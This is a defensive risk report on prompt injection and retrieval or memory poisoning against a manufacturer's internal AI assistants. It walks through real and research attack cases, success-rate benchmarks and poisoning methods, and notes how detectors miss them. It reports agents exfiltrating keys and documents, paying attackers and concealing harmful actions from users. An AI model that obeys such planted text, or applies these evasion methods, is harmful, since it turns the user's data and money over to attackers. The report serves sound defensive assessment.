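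Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code, so the attack also worked outside the laboratory. Sentry, which learned of the problem on 3 June 2026, blocked one string but declined to fix the cause. That refusal is defensible, because an error-reporting service must accept text it can't verify, and the agent turns that text into a command. SecurityWeek later described a variant in which Sentry's own AI agent adopted the false fix and passed it to a coding agent that trusted it.

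Moving the model in-house would barely change this attack. The command runs where the agent runs, regardless of which server holds the model's weights, and that may be a developer's laptop with passwords and access keys on it. Tenet's results cover commercial agents, though, so they don't show how often an open-weight model would run the command.

**An uploaded file.** Atlassian's agent Rovo works across Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which many firms use as a wiki. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. Hidden text in the guide makes Rovo add ticket and wiki contents to a web address and open it, which sends them to the attacker. Nobody has to approve this, and a user who reopens the chat later sees only the suggested ticket changes. A support ticket from a customer could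 carry the same hidden text.

The attack worked even when an organisation had switched off web search, because Rovo still had the tool that opens web pages. PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and published its findings more than two months later, when the flaw was still not fixed.

A firm running a similar agent on its own servers could block connections to unknown addresses at the network level, regardless of the agent's settings. It would then need to keep its list of permitted addresses up to date. Brodt and colleagues describe ForcedLeak, a 2025 demonstration against Salesforce's agent, in which an approved domain had expired and was for sale for $5.

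### Attacks that continue after the first message

Planted text can do more than trigger one theft. Brodt and colleagues call text that behaves like malware inside an AI application "promptware", and they divide promptware attacks into seven stages. The text enters the model's input (initial access) and gets past the model's safety limits (privilege escalation). The attack may then identify the available data and tools (reconnaissance), survive in memory or a document store (persistence), receive new instructions from the attacker (command and control), and spread to other users or systems (lateral movement). Finally, it steals or damages something (actions on objective).

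They apply this scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and find at least 21 that cross four or more stages. The paper's introduction gives 15, but its table supports the higher number. No case in the table crosses more than five. The cases from 2023 crossed two or three, so the attacks researchers demonstrate have become longer.

An attack can have a high stage count without being sophisticated. EchoLeak counts as four stages partly because the email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot fetched it. The scheme treats that as persistence, though every email stays in the mailbox in the same way. Brodt and colleagues also chose prominent cases, most of them researchers' demonstrations, so we can't infer from the 21 out of 36 what share of criminal attempts get that far.

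The stages are more useful for checking what an internal system makes possible. Command and control, for example, requires persistence and a model that fetches text from the internet. A model without web access can't fetch new orders from there, although an attacker who can keep sending mail can deliver them more slowly. In an earlier version of the paper, Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026) observe that if a chatbot has no connections, an attacker can only manipulate its text. Beyond that, the damage depends on the model's tools, its permissions, and whether a person must confirm its actions. In a Lawfare article also titled *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) advise defenders to assume that hostile text will get in and to break the chain at a later stage.

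### When staff inject prompts directly

An employee who gets an internal model to swear or reveal its system prompt is misusing it, which is a matter for their manager. Intrinsec likewise treats direct injection as mostly misuse unless the model can reach sensitive data or take actions.

It becomes a security problem when the model has permissions that the user lacks. Suppose the chat application searches files through one powerful account and relies on the system prompt to keep salaries secret. Any employee, or anyone with a stolen login, can try different wordings until one reveals them. If the application searches with each user's own permissions, the same person can retrieve only what they could already see on the file share. The same applies to tools. In the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, an employee outside the IT department gets an agent to delete the firewall logs.

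An attack can appear to succeed when it hasn't. Intrinsec cites a test by the company Resecurity in which a model, after some role play, made up a realistic-looking list of a server's user accounts. A firm should compare the output with the real file before it reports a data leak.

### The manufacturer's three uses

The five conditions look quite different for each of the manufacturer's systems.

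| Condition | (a) Chat over wiki and file shares | (b) Assistant for mail and invoices | (c) Agent for tickets and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker can place text | Staff can; an outsider needs someone to save a file | Anyone who knows an address | Customers and authors of outside software |
| Model reads it | If it matches a question | As a matter of routine | As a matter of routine |
| Model follows it | Possible | Possible | Possible |
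| Something valuable in reach | Files the employee may open | One message, or the whole mailbox | Source code, customer records, passwords in files |
| Way out or action | Answer on the employee's screen | Summary on the clerk's screen | Replies, changed records, commands |

An attack through chat over the wiki often fails at the first or last step. An outsider has to get a file onto a share, and the file then has to match somebody's question. Even if the model follows instructions in the file, its answer goes only to the employee who asked. The outsider can collect documents only if the chat page loads outside images or shows links the employee might click. Without those, an outsider can still mislead the employee, for example with planted false facts.

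An insider who can edit the wiki already has the first link in the attack chain. They might plant text that takes effect when a colleague in payroll asks a question that brings salary files into the model's input. The salaries would then appear on the screen of the colleague, who is already allowed to see them. The insider would still need a way to retrieve them, and a chat system that can't write anywhere doesn't provide one.

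In the mail assistant, the first two links in the chain are always present, because its job is to read strangers' messages. The risk depends largely on what else it can see. If it handles one message at a time and then forgets it, attackers can steal only the text they sent. They can still distort the summary, for instance by making it describe a new bank account as already verified, but the phone call to the known supplier would catch that. If the assistant can also search the rest of the mailbox for background, the firm has recreated most of the conditions EchoLeak needed, and safety depends on how the summary page handles images and hyperlinks.

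The agent for tickets and code has every link between a prompt injection and harm. Nassi and colleagues describe a demonstration called AgentFlayer that follows almost the same route. An attacker submits a support ticket, which the firm's software copies from the customer help desk into Jira. A developer later asks the coding tool Cursor to summarise open tickets. If Cursor is allowed to run actions without asking, it searches the code and local files for passwords and sends them to the attacker.

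At the manufacturer, the attacker might not need a web address. The agent answers customers, so a customer who plants text in a ticket could receive the stolen material in the reply. Blocking unknown addresses wouldn't stop this, because replying to customers is the agent's job. The manufacturer could use one agent for tickets and another for code, with separate permissions. This would prevent a customer's message from exposing the source code, as long as the ticket agent doesn't pass the customer's text to the code agent.

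## Estimating how often prompt injection is tried and how often it works

In all three of the manufacturer's systems, the model might follow planted text. To quantify the risk, the firm needs to estimate both how often attackers try and how often an attempt succeeds, which people often confuse. If half the attacks in a test succeed, the firm learns how often attacks like these work once someone has planted the text, but not how often anyone plants it. The number of incidents depends on both, so a firm with a weak model has none if nobody attacks it, and even the best model on the market won't prevent them all if the firm receives enough hostile mail.

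It is much easier to measure how often prompt injection works than how often attackers try it, because researchers can attack a model thousands of times in a laboratory. Real attempts arrive in private mailboxes and ticket queues, where outsiders can't count them.

### How often a try succeeds

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a leaderboard from November 2026, measures it on the kind of work a firm might give an agent. The company planted attacks in long office tasks from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark. One task is to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. The attackers' goals include data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems.

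Here are eight of the 22 models, with the leaderboard's 95% margins of error:

| Model | Weights | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 31.4% ± 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 39.0% ± 6.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 50.0% ± 7.1 |
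| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | Open | 51.4% ± 7.1 |

A firm can host only open-weight models. Raschka ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among these. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of the older Kimi K3 by 27 July 2026, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

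The error margins of the leading closed models overlap, so their order is uncertain. The gap between them and the open-weight models is too large to be chance. Keeping the weights closed doesn't protect a model, though. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as badly as Kimi K3, and xAI's Grok 4.5 did worst of all, at 91.4%. The figure for its successor, Grok 4.7, was 33.3%, so a developer can apparently improve a great deal between versions. But attacks succeeded more often against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro than against Kimi K3, so a firm that upgrades for better benchmark scores may get a model that is easier to hijack.

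PromptArmor labels its results "k=5". In such tests, k is normally the number of times the tester runs each case, because a model can respond differently to the same input. The label leaves open how the five runs become one result. If the figure is an average, then 10.0% is the chance that a single try succeeds against Claude Fable 5.2. But if a case counts as a success when any of its five runs succeeds, 10.0% is the chance over five tries. Assuming independent tries, the chance p of each one then follows from

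1 − (1 − p)^5 = 0.10,

which makes p about 2.1%. The same calculation turns Kimi K3.1 Pro's 50.0% into about 13%. The percentages themselves don't settle the matter. All 22 are multiples of 1/210 after rounding, which fits 42 cases with five runs each, but also 210 cases that each count once. The ranking is the same either way.

PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it benefits when models look vulnerable. It also advertises that its attacks succeed against leading models more often than those in other benchmarks. The rates therefore describe a capable attacker with proven techniques, and an average criminal would probably succeed less often. Every model ran at medium effort, which sets how much it reasons before acting, and results might differ at other settings.

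### An official test and a public competition

CAISI has no security product to sell, and it tested open-weight models much as a firm would run them, on its own cloud servers and without extra filters. It gave an agent simulated mail, calendars and documents with instructions planted in them. CAISI first tried 31 publicly available attacks, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these attacks than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This search covered only one malicious task and one route, so the order might change in a broader test.

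The attack success rate against GLM-5.2 is thus zero for public attacks and 39.0% on PromptArmor's leaderboard. The tasks differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the public attacks are old and the model's developer has had time to train against them. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* showed in January 2025 how much tailoring matters. The strongest existing attack worked on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. After testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for that model, the best one worked 81% of the time. A firm that tests its own model against a list of attacks from the internet may therefore find that none of them work, but this is little evidence that the model would resist attacks tailored to it.

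CAISI's comparison somewhat favours the closed models because it tested them with their providers' additional safeguards switched on, as the public gets them, while the open-weight models had only the safeguards they learned in training. This fairly reflects what a firm gets when it first deploys a model, but some of the gap may come from filters that the firm could add itself. CAISI had already found a gap in September 2025, when agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were 12 times more likely than agents on leading US models to follow malicious instructions.

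*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models for shares of a $40,000 prize pool. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed this from the user in its final reply. In one scenario, a marketing email told an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

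Of 271,588 prompt injection attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than the Claude and GPT models, with Kimi K2 at 4.8%. Agents that use business tools were easier to hijack (4.8%) than coding agents (2.5%). All of these models are at least a year old, so the individual scores matter less now than the patterns.

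These rates are much lower than those on PromptArmor's leaderboard, largely because the competition counted every attempt, including people's rough drafts. Finished attacks succeeded much more often. When Dziemian and colleagues later replayed 2,679 attacks that had each worked against at least one model, the attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, 30% of the time against Kimi K2 and 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. The same model may therefore have a reported rate of 5% or 50%, depending on whether the test counts an attacker's drafts or only the final version.

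Even the low rates are higher than a real attacker should expect. Competitors saw the whole conversation before they wrote their text and knew which action they needed to trigger. Someone writing to the manufacturer's accounts department would have neither advantage, which is why Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-message attacks.

The AI companies' own figures are also hard to compare. VentureBeat contrasts two published results, a robustness score of 0.963 and an attack success rate of 31.5%. The robustness score covers known attacks on one part of a product. The success rate is per attempt for an adaptive attacker across 129 browser environments. Subtracting 0.963 from one therefore doesn't give a figure that can be compared with 31.5%.

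### What this means for a firm that hosts open weights

The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed models in general ability. They are further behind in resisting injection, at least on PromptArmor's leaderboard, where attacks on Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded five times as often as attacks on Claude Fable 5.2. General ability is also a poor guide to resistance. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between attack success rates and scores on a science test (r = −0.31), which could easily be chance. A firm therefore has to look up or measure resistance separately. For a job like summarising invoices, it may do better with a slightly less capable model that is harder to hijack.

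Open weights also help attackers prepare, because they can download the same model and practise on it for as long as they like, without a provider who might notice and close their account. They still don't know the firm's system prompt, tools or filters, so an attack that works on their copy may fail against the firm.

Attackers don't need to know which model the firm uses. The 44 replayed attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models in the competition. None of the replayed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked against Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes this asymmetry. An attack that works on a strong closed model has a good chance of working on weaker ones. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and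 colleagues also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models.

None of these tests covers a model that a firm has fine-tuned on its own support tickets. The manufacturer fine-tunes its model every quarter, and each time the published score becomes a less reliable guide to that model. After every round of training, the manufacturer would have to repeat at least a small test, with attacks written for its own mail and ticket systems.

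### What repeated tries do to a small chance

An attacker can send more than one message. If each try succeeds with chance p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each injection attempt has an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, after ten attempts and 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, after a hundred. A low success rate per attempt is therefore little reassurance if a system reads thousands of outside messages.

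Real tries aren't independent, meaning that the result of one can carry information about the next. Suppose an attacker sends the same message 100 times, and 2% is the average success rate over many possible messages. At one extreme, every message has a 2% chance each time the model reads it, and the attacker has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. At the other extreme, 2% of messages always work and the rest never do, so repeating the message leaves the chance at 2%.

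Tests of prompt injection differ in how many tries they give the attacker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for one, ten and 100 tries from a benchmark by the company Gray Swan. In its 2025 experiments, CAISI repeated each of five kinds of attack 25 times against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model and number of tries | Success with one try | Success with repeated tries | Prediction for independent tries |
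|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 10 tries | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 100 tries | 4.7% | 63% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 25 tries | 57% | 80% | Almost 100% |

The formula's estimate is nearly right for ten tries but much too high for 100, probably because some attacks and tasks have almost no chance of success however often the attacker repeats them. CAISI found that success rates differed widely between its five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Chance also plays a part, since many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model.

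A firm's own set-up makes the outcomes of the attempts even more closely linked, because all 100 messages pass through the same mail filter and reach the same model with the same system prompt. If the filter detects a phrase the attacker reuses, it may stop every message. If an employee reports one message, the security team can use it to find the other 99. But if the first message gets through and works, the next will probably work too.

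Attackers' skill also varies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 5.7 million messages that participants in the company's competitions sent to 26 models. The competitions include attempts to make models produce forbidden content as well as prompt injections. Overall, 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, but the successes came from only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, who succeeded repeatedly. In the newest competition, in November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models. A firm targeted by a skilled attacker should expect a higher success rate than its model's average.

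Competitors could see how the model replied and change their text accordingly. An attacker who emails the manufacturer's invoice assistant gets no such feedback, because the summary appears on a clerk's screen. If no money arrives, the attacker can't tell whether a filter removed the message, the model ignored the instruction, or the clerk phoned the supplier, so the next attempt is little better than a guess.

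In tests on chat systems, attackers succeeded more often when they could respond to the model's answers. Cisco found that attacks over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single messages against eight open-weight models. Among 15 closed models, success rates ranged from about 2% to 65% for single messages and from about 8% to 88% for attacks over several turns. The tests didn't involve planted mail, so the ratios may not carry over to it.

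An attacker can learn more from the manufacturer's ticket agent than from its mail assistant, because the ticket agent writes back to customers. A customer can try one wording, read the reply and try another, and an employee with a login can do the same in chat. Attackers can also get feedback from a hidden attack like EchoLeak, where they learn from the request for an image that the text worked. The formula for independent tries can therefore understate the danger from somebody who learns from the replies, although it overstates the danger from somebody who keeps resending the same mail.

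### How often attackers try

The broadest count comes from Google's search for planted instructions on the public web, published in April 2026. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that captures 2 to 3 billion pages each month. It first used software to find pages with typical phrases, such as an order to ignore instructions. It then used its Gemini model to assess whether the text was out of place on the page, and people checked what remained. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because research papers and security blogs quote the same phrases.

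Many of the real injections were pranks or attempts to influence summaries. Some website owners wanted AI assistants to recommend their business, and others wanted to keep AI systems away, including one who sent them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found few injections aimed at stealing data, and these were cruder than attacks researchers published in 2025. Several pages contained commands to delete the reader's files, which Google thought unlikely to work.

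The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That could mean an increase from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200, and either would be a tiny share of the billions of pages on the web. At that pace, the number would triple in a year, but three months are too short to establish a trend. Google expects more and better attacks because agents are becoming more valuable targets and automation is making attacks cheaper.

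*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, has a more alarmed tone. It comes from Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products against these attacks. The paper describes web-based injection as "actively weaponized" and identifies 22 techniques for building and hiding the injected text. The attackers' aims included unauthorised payments, data theft and destruction. In the main example, from December 2025, a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount contained hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve the advert. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working against an ad-checking system in use.

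The two reports contradict each other less than their tone suggests. Google searched a general archive, where criminal pages are rare, while Unit 42 used data from security products designed to find them. Unit 42 also rates an attack's severity by what the attacker wants, so a page with instructions for an agent to delete a database counts as critical even if no current model would obey.

Two later reports describe attempts with a clearer way to make money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) covers two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found in July. In one, attackers set up a fake documentation page for a piece of Python software and raised its ranking in search results. Hidden text told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error and gave them instructions for paying in cryptocurrency. Zscaler sent its own agent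 to the page with 26 different models, and four made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini.

Four in 26 is 15% of the models Zscaler chose, not 15% of visits by real agents. Most agents have no cryptocurrency wallet to pay from. Attackers would also need more than 16,000 payments of $3 to take as much as the typical business email compromise in Verizon's claims.

Zscaler's other case was a fake copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that described it as the authoritative site. Two models rated the fake as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the real site. The manufacturer could do the same in its mail assistant by always showing the model the stored supplier record next to the invoice, though a phone call is still a safer check.

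The report closest to the manufacturer's situation dates from October. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the email security company Barracuda analysed phishing mail that targets an employee and the employee's AI assistant at the same time. The message looked internal because its sender and recipient addresses were identical, and it came from a public-sector domain with a good reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment aimed at the employee. Hidden text could make the assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent, in case the employee had overlooked it.

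Barracuda also describes an otherwise ordinary invoice fraud email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a "priority action" to its summary, which was to change the supplier's payment details. Barracuda didn't disclose how common such emails are, but adding hidden text to an email they are already sending takes phishers almost no extra effort. Attackers may therefore start doing it routinely, even if it hardly ever works and they don't know whether the recipient has an assistant.

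None of these four reports identifies a victim who lost money or data to an injection. By comparison, the FBI receives more than 20,000 complaints a year about business email compromise. Injections can work despite the lack of known victims. In research by Tenet, test code ran at more than 100 companies that weren't expecting it.

Part of the explanation may be that nobody recognises the cases. A clerk who pays a false invoice after reading a doctored AI summary will report only a false invoice. The hidden text is in the source of an email that nobody opens again, and unless the firm has kept the assistant's input and output, an investigator has no reason to suspect the model. Payment fraud figures could therefore already include losses from prompt injection. These are unlikely to be a large share, since most firms that lose money to payment fraud are deceived without an AI assistant being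 involved.

### Why web scans say little about mail and internal documents

Google's scan covers only public web pages. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or block crawlers, so it leaves out most social media. It also leaves out mailboxes, ticket queues, shared drives and company wikis, where the manufacturer's model gets nearly all of its text.

Attackers also use email differently from web pages. Someone who plants text on a web page has to wait for an agent to read it and can't choose whose agent that will be. Someone who sends an email can choose the firm, mention a real supplier and reach the target the same day. The attacker has no reason to publish that email where Google or a competitor might find it, so the web figures could be far too low for a firm that an attacker has singled out. They have almost no bearing on the risk to a firm whose model never opens a web page.

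The search method also starts from known phrases, and Google acknowledges that it may miss unusual ones. A search for typical phrases would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, just as Microsoft's classifier did. The low sophistication of the attacks found is partly to be expected, because the method finds the least sophisticated attacks most easily.

A firm can get a better estimate from its own records. The manufacturer could search a year of incoming mail and tickets as Google searched the web, first scanning for typical injection phrases and hidden text, then having a person read the hits. It should expect many false alarms from security newsletters and from marketing mail, which often contains invisible text for innocent reasons. The count will be too low, but it will at least cover the text that the firm's model reads.

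Multiplying such a count by the success rate gives the expected number of successes. Suppose the manufacturer finds 20 planted messages in a year, and its model follows 2% of those it reads. It should then expect 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 successes a year, or one every two and a half years. At 13%, which is Kimi K3.1 Pro's rate on one reading of PromptArmor's figures, it should expect 2.6 a year. The tries don't have to be independent, because the result is an average, not the chance of at least one success. The damage from each success depends on what the assistant can reach and whether the clerk still phones the supplier.

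## Checking whether the documents and memory a model reads can be poisoned

In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants false information in the documents a model reads. This can make the model give a wrong answer without giving it any instructions. If an attacker puts a false bank account for a supplier in the manufacturer's wiki, the chat assistant may repeat it to whoever asks. A filter that scans for planted commands won't catch it, because the text contains only a false fact.

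### How a planted passage changes an answer

A retrieval system scores each stored passage by how close its vector, the list of numbers that represents it, is to the question's. It places the k closest passages in the model's input. A planted passage has to score high enough to be among those k, and it then has to convince the model:

P(success) = P(fetched) × P(model gives the false answer, once fetched)

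Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested both steps in *PoisonedRAG*, a USENIX Security 2025 paper, by planting five texts for each of 100 questions in a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. When the planted texts only copied the question, the system always fetched them, but the model gave the attacker's answer just 3% of the time. Fluent false statements produced that answer 69% of the time, although the system fetched only about half of them. Texts that combined the two produced it 97% of the time.

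Five planted texts among 2.7 million made up almost everything the model read, because the system fetched only five passages per question and 96% of those were planted. The size of the store therefore hardly matters compared with the number of genuine passages that answer the same question.

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) allowed the attacker only one planted text per question. Under that limit, the PoisonedRAG method worked 48% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Their own method, CorruptRAG, worked 84% to 98% of the time, because its planted text also includes a claim that the correct answer is out of date. They also tested a detector that uses a language model to spot attacks. It caught 95% of planted instructions but only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts, and it wrongly flagged a fifth of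 genuine texts.

### What the attacker needs to know, and what competes

In both experiments, the attacker knew the exact wording of the question. Real users word their questions differently, and real systems cut documents into chunks, which can split a planted text in two. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, found that rewording the question lowered the success rates of earlier attacks by a further 40 to 50 points. They then trained a small model to write texts that work despite both rewording and splitting. Its success rate was 88% with the expected wording and fell by only 7 points with other wordings. An attacker therefore needs to guess only the topic, which is easy for a question that every accounts department asks.

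Correct texts in the store hinder poisoning more effectively. When Zhang and colleagues added more of them, the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack fell from 69% to 14%, though CorruptRAG still worked about 80% of the time. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also found that attack success rates were consistently lower in stores with more correct texts.

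*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, is probably the most realistic test for a firm. It tests whether planted passages can make an assistant built on the official guidance to UK building regulations give wrong values, such as the width of an escape stair. With five planted passages per question, the attack worked on 33 of 150 questions (22%). The system retrieved planted text every time, even when there was only one planted passage, so the attack usually failed because the model didn't adopt the false value. The scoring was also stricter than in the earlier studies, because an answer that included a correct value didn't count as a success. Wrong answers sounded about as certain as right ones, so a user couldn't have spotted them by tone.

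False documents still mislead newer models. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) tested agents that search the web. With a standard prompt, false evidence misled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol in roughly 30% to 52% of the cases where they encountered it, depending on how sophisticated the evidence was.

All these attackers added texts to a store. Someone who can edit an internal wiki can instead change the genuine page, which the system already fetches for the right questions. The edit also replaces the correct answer, and since a company wiki often has only one page on a subject, little may be left to contradict the false version. The published success rates may therefore be too low for an attacker who can edit the right page, although they are probably too high for an outsider who has to get a new document into the store.

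### Why filters are a weak defence

Most published defences check passages after the system has fetched them. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 evaluations of such defences and found that at least eight used planted texts containing the target question word for word. A filter can learn to detect that repetition without detecting anything false. When they removed the repeated question from the PoisonedRAG texts, the system still fetched 93% of them, but the share that one published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. Twelve of the 21 evaluations reported no false-alarm rate. Kumar and Sahaym don't try to detect well-written falsehoods from legitimate sources, such as an altered supplier page.

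The number of planted texts also matters. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested a detector that stopped 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage and none with five. TrustRAG, a defence that compares the fetched passages with each other and with what the model already knows, did better. With one planted passage, it reduced the share of answers that endorsed the falsehood from 35% to 11% on one set of questions and from 42% to 7% on another. But these were general-knowledge questions. A model has never learned the account numbers of the manufacturer's suppliers, so it would have no knowledge of its own to compare with the passages.

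Simply warning the model about unreliable evidence raised those shares to 61% and 55%. Dahal and Xiong used Llama 3 8B, a small and old model. In the test of web search agents, a warning generally helped newer models but didn't fully protect them. A firm should therefore test the warning on its own model before relying on it.

A defence can also appear to work because the system stops answering. He tried a checker that compared each answer with the sources it cited. It met the target for stopping attacks by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, but it also reduced accuracy on clean questions by up to 74 points. Staff would soon stop using such an assistant. Anyone buying a filter needs to know how often it refuses and how accurate the system remains when nobody is attacking it.

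### Assistants that remember

Some assistants save notes during one conversation and put them into the model's input in later ones. This memory is a small document store that the model can write to, so an attacker without an account may be able to plant text in it through a web page or an email the assistant reads.

The 31 companies that hid prompts in web links were trying to poison the memory of public assistants. Microsoft (2026), which found them, calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Over 60 days, its researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and collected at least 50 different prompts from more than a dozen industries. Most were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

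All 31 were real businesses, including a security vendor. The attack suits marketing because free software adds the button to a website, and the company doesn't need to know who clicks it. A slightly better chance of being recommended to thousands of people is worth money to a seller, but much less to a thief, who needs a particular person to make a particular payment. Microsoft counted attempts and says their effect varied between assistants and over time, so the number of changed recommendations is unknown.

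An internal assistant is less exposed to these buttons because the company behind the website would have to know the assistant's address. The firm hosting the assistant can also stop its chat page from accepting prompts through links. But a document or email can contain the same request, which may work if the model can save notes while reading outside text.

The evidence on memory poisoning is less conclusive than the headline success rates make it look. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites an earlier attack that used only ordinary queries. That attack reportedly got its text into memory more than 95% of the time and achieved its goal more than 70% of the time on most datasets, but largely under idealised conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports that another attack worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, so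 removing duplicates would prevent it.

A note can do harm only if the application saves it, fetches it in a later session and lets it affect that session's task. *MemoryDojo* (2026) measures these steps separately for five memory systems, which is more useful to a defender than a single success rate. *MemPoison* (2026) found that checking notes when the application saves them is much less effective when the attack is subtler than a plainly false note, so these checks aren't enough. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) adds that saving and fetching notes freely makes agents better at long tasks but also easier to poison. The manufacturer's ticket agent has little need to remember one customer's messages when it answers another, so the firm can switch that memory off.

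### Who can write to the store, and what else they could do

Every attack on a document store requires a way to write to it, and most people who can write to an internal store could gain more by using their access for something else.

| Who | How their text gets in | More direct use of the same access | When poisoning may still appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Wiki pages, shared files | Copy files, abuse payments they handle | They want to influence a decision that somebody else makes |
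| Contractors | Project folders | Copy project documents | They want the firm to choose their product or renew their contract |
| Intruder with a staff account | Anything the account can edit | Read mail, send payment requests from a real address, prepare ransomware | The account can edit an important page but can't reach money or secrets |
| Outsiders | Tickets, forms, invoices, tender documents | None, because they have no account | Sending text is their only route, and it costs almost nothing |

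Poisoning makes the most sense for an attacker who can edit a page but has no authority over the decisions that depend on it. A junior employee can't approve a supplier but may be able to edit the page that compares suppliers. A saboteur may want a wrong torque value in a maintenance guide, and stealing the guide wouldn't achieve that. Poisoning also makes sense against agents, since they may act before a person reads the answer. Intrinsec describes research in which planted documents made an agent send a request to an internal service.

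Intrinsec's collection includes research cases of knowledge-base poisoning but no real incidents. We would expect this if people with write access usually prefer to steal files or money, but it is weak evidence because poisoning, like prompt injection, can easily go unrecognised.

The people who can change the index may also outnumber those who can edit the wiki. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) notes that FAISS, a vector search library, has no built-in support for document ownership or write permissions, so the application around it has to enforce them. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) describes a company database of source code with about 42 million entries, which AI agents consulted through one shared connection. The connection didn't check individual permissions, so any logged-in user could alter the data.

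### One altered supplier page

Suppose an intruder has stolen the login of someone in the manufacturer's purchasing department. The wiki has a page for each supplier, which everyone in purchasing can edit. The intruder changes the bank account and phone number on the page for a supplier that regularly receives $50,000 payments. The connector copies the new version into the index overnight. The next day, a clerk asks the chat assistant where to send the payment.

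The system may fetch old invoices with the real account number along with the altered page, in which case the model may choose either number or mention the conflict. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI agents that do security work, found that an attack's success depended partly on whether the agent had evidence that could disprove the false claim. Here, the supplier record in the accounts system would be such evidence, if the assistant can see it.

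To compare this with ordinary payment fraud, suppose the clerk consults the assistant for one payment in ten, and the system fetches the altered page 90% of the time. The model then repeats the false account half the time, and one false account in ten gets past the phone call to the supplier's known number. The chance of success for each payment is

0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45%.

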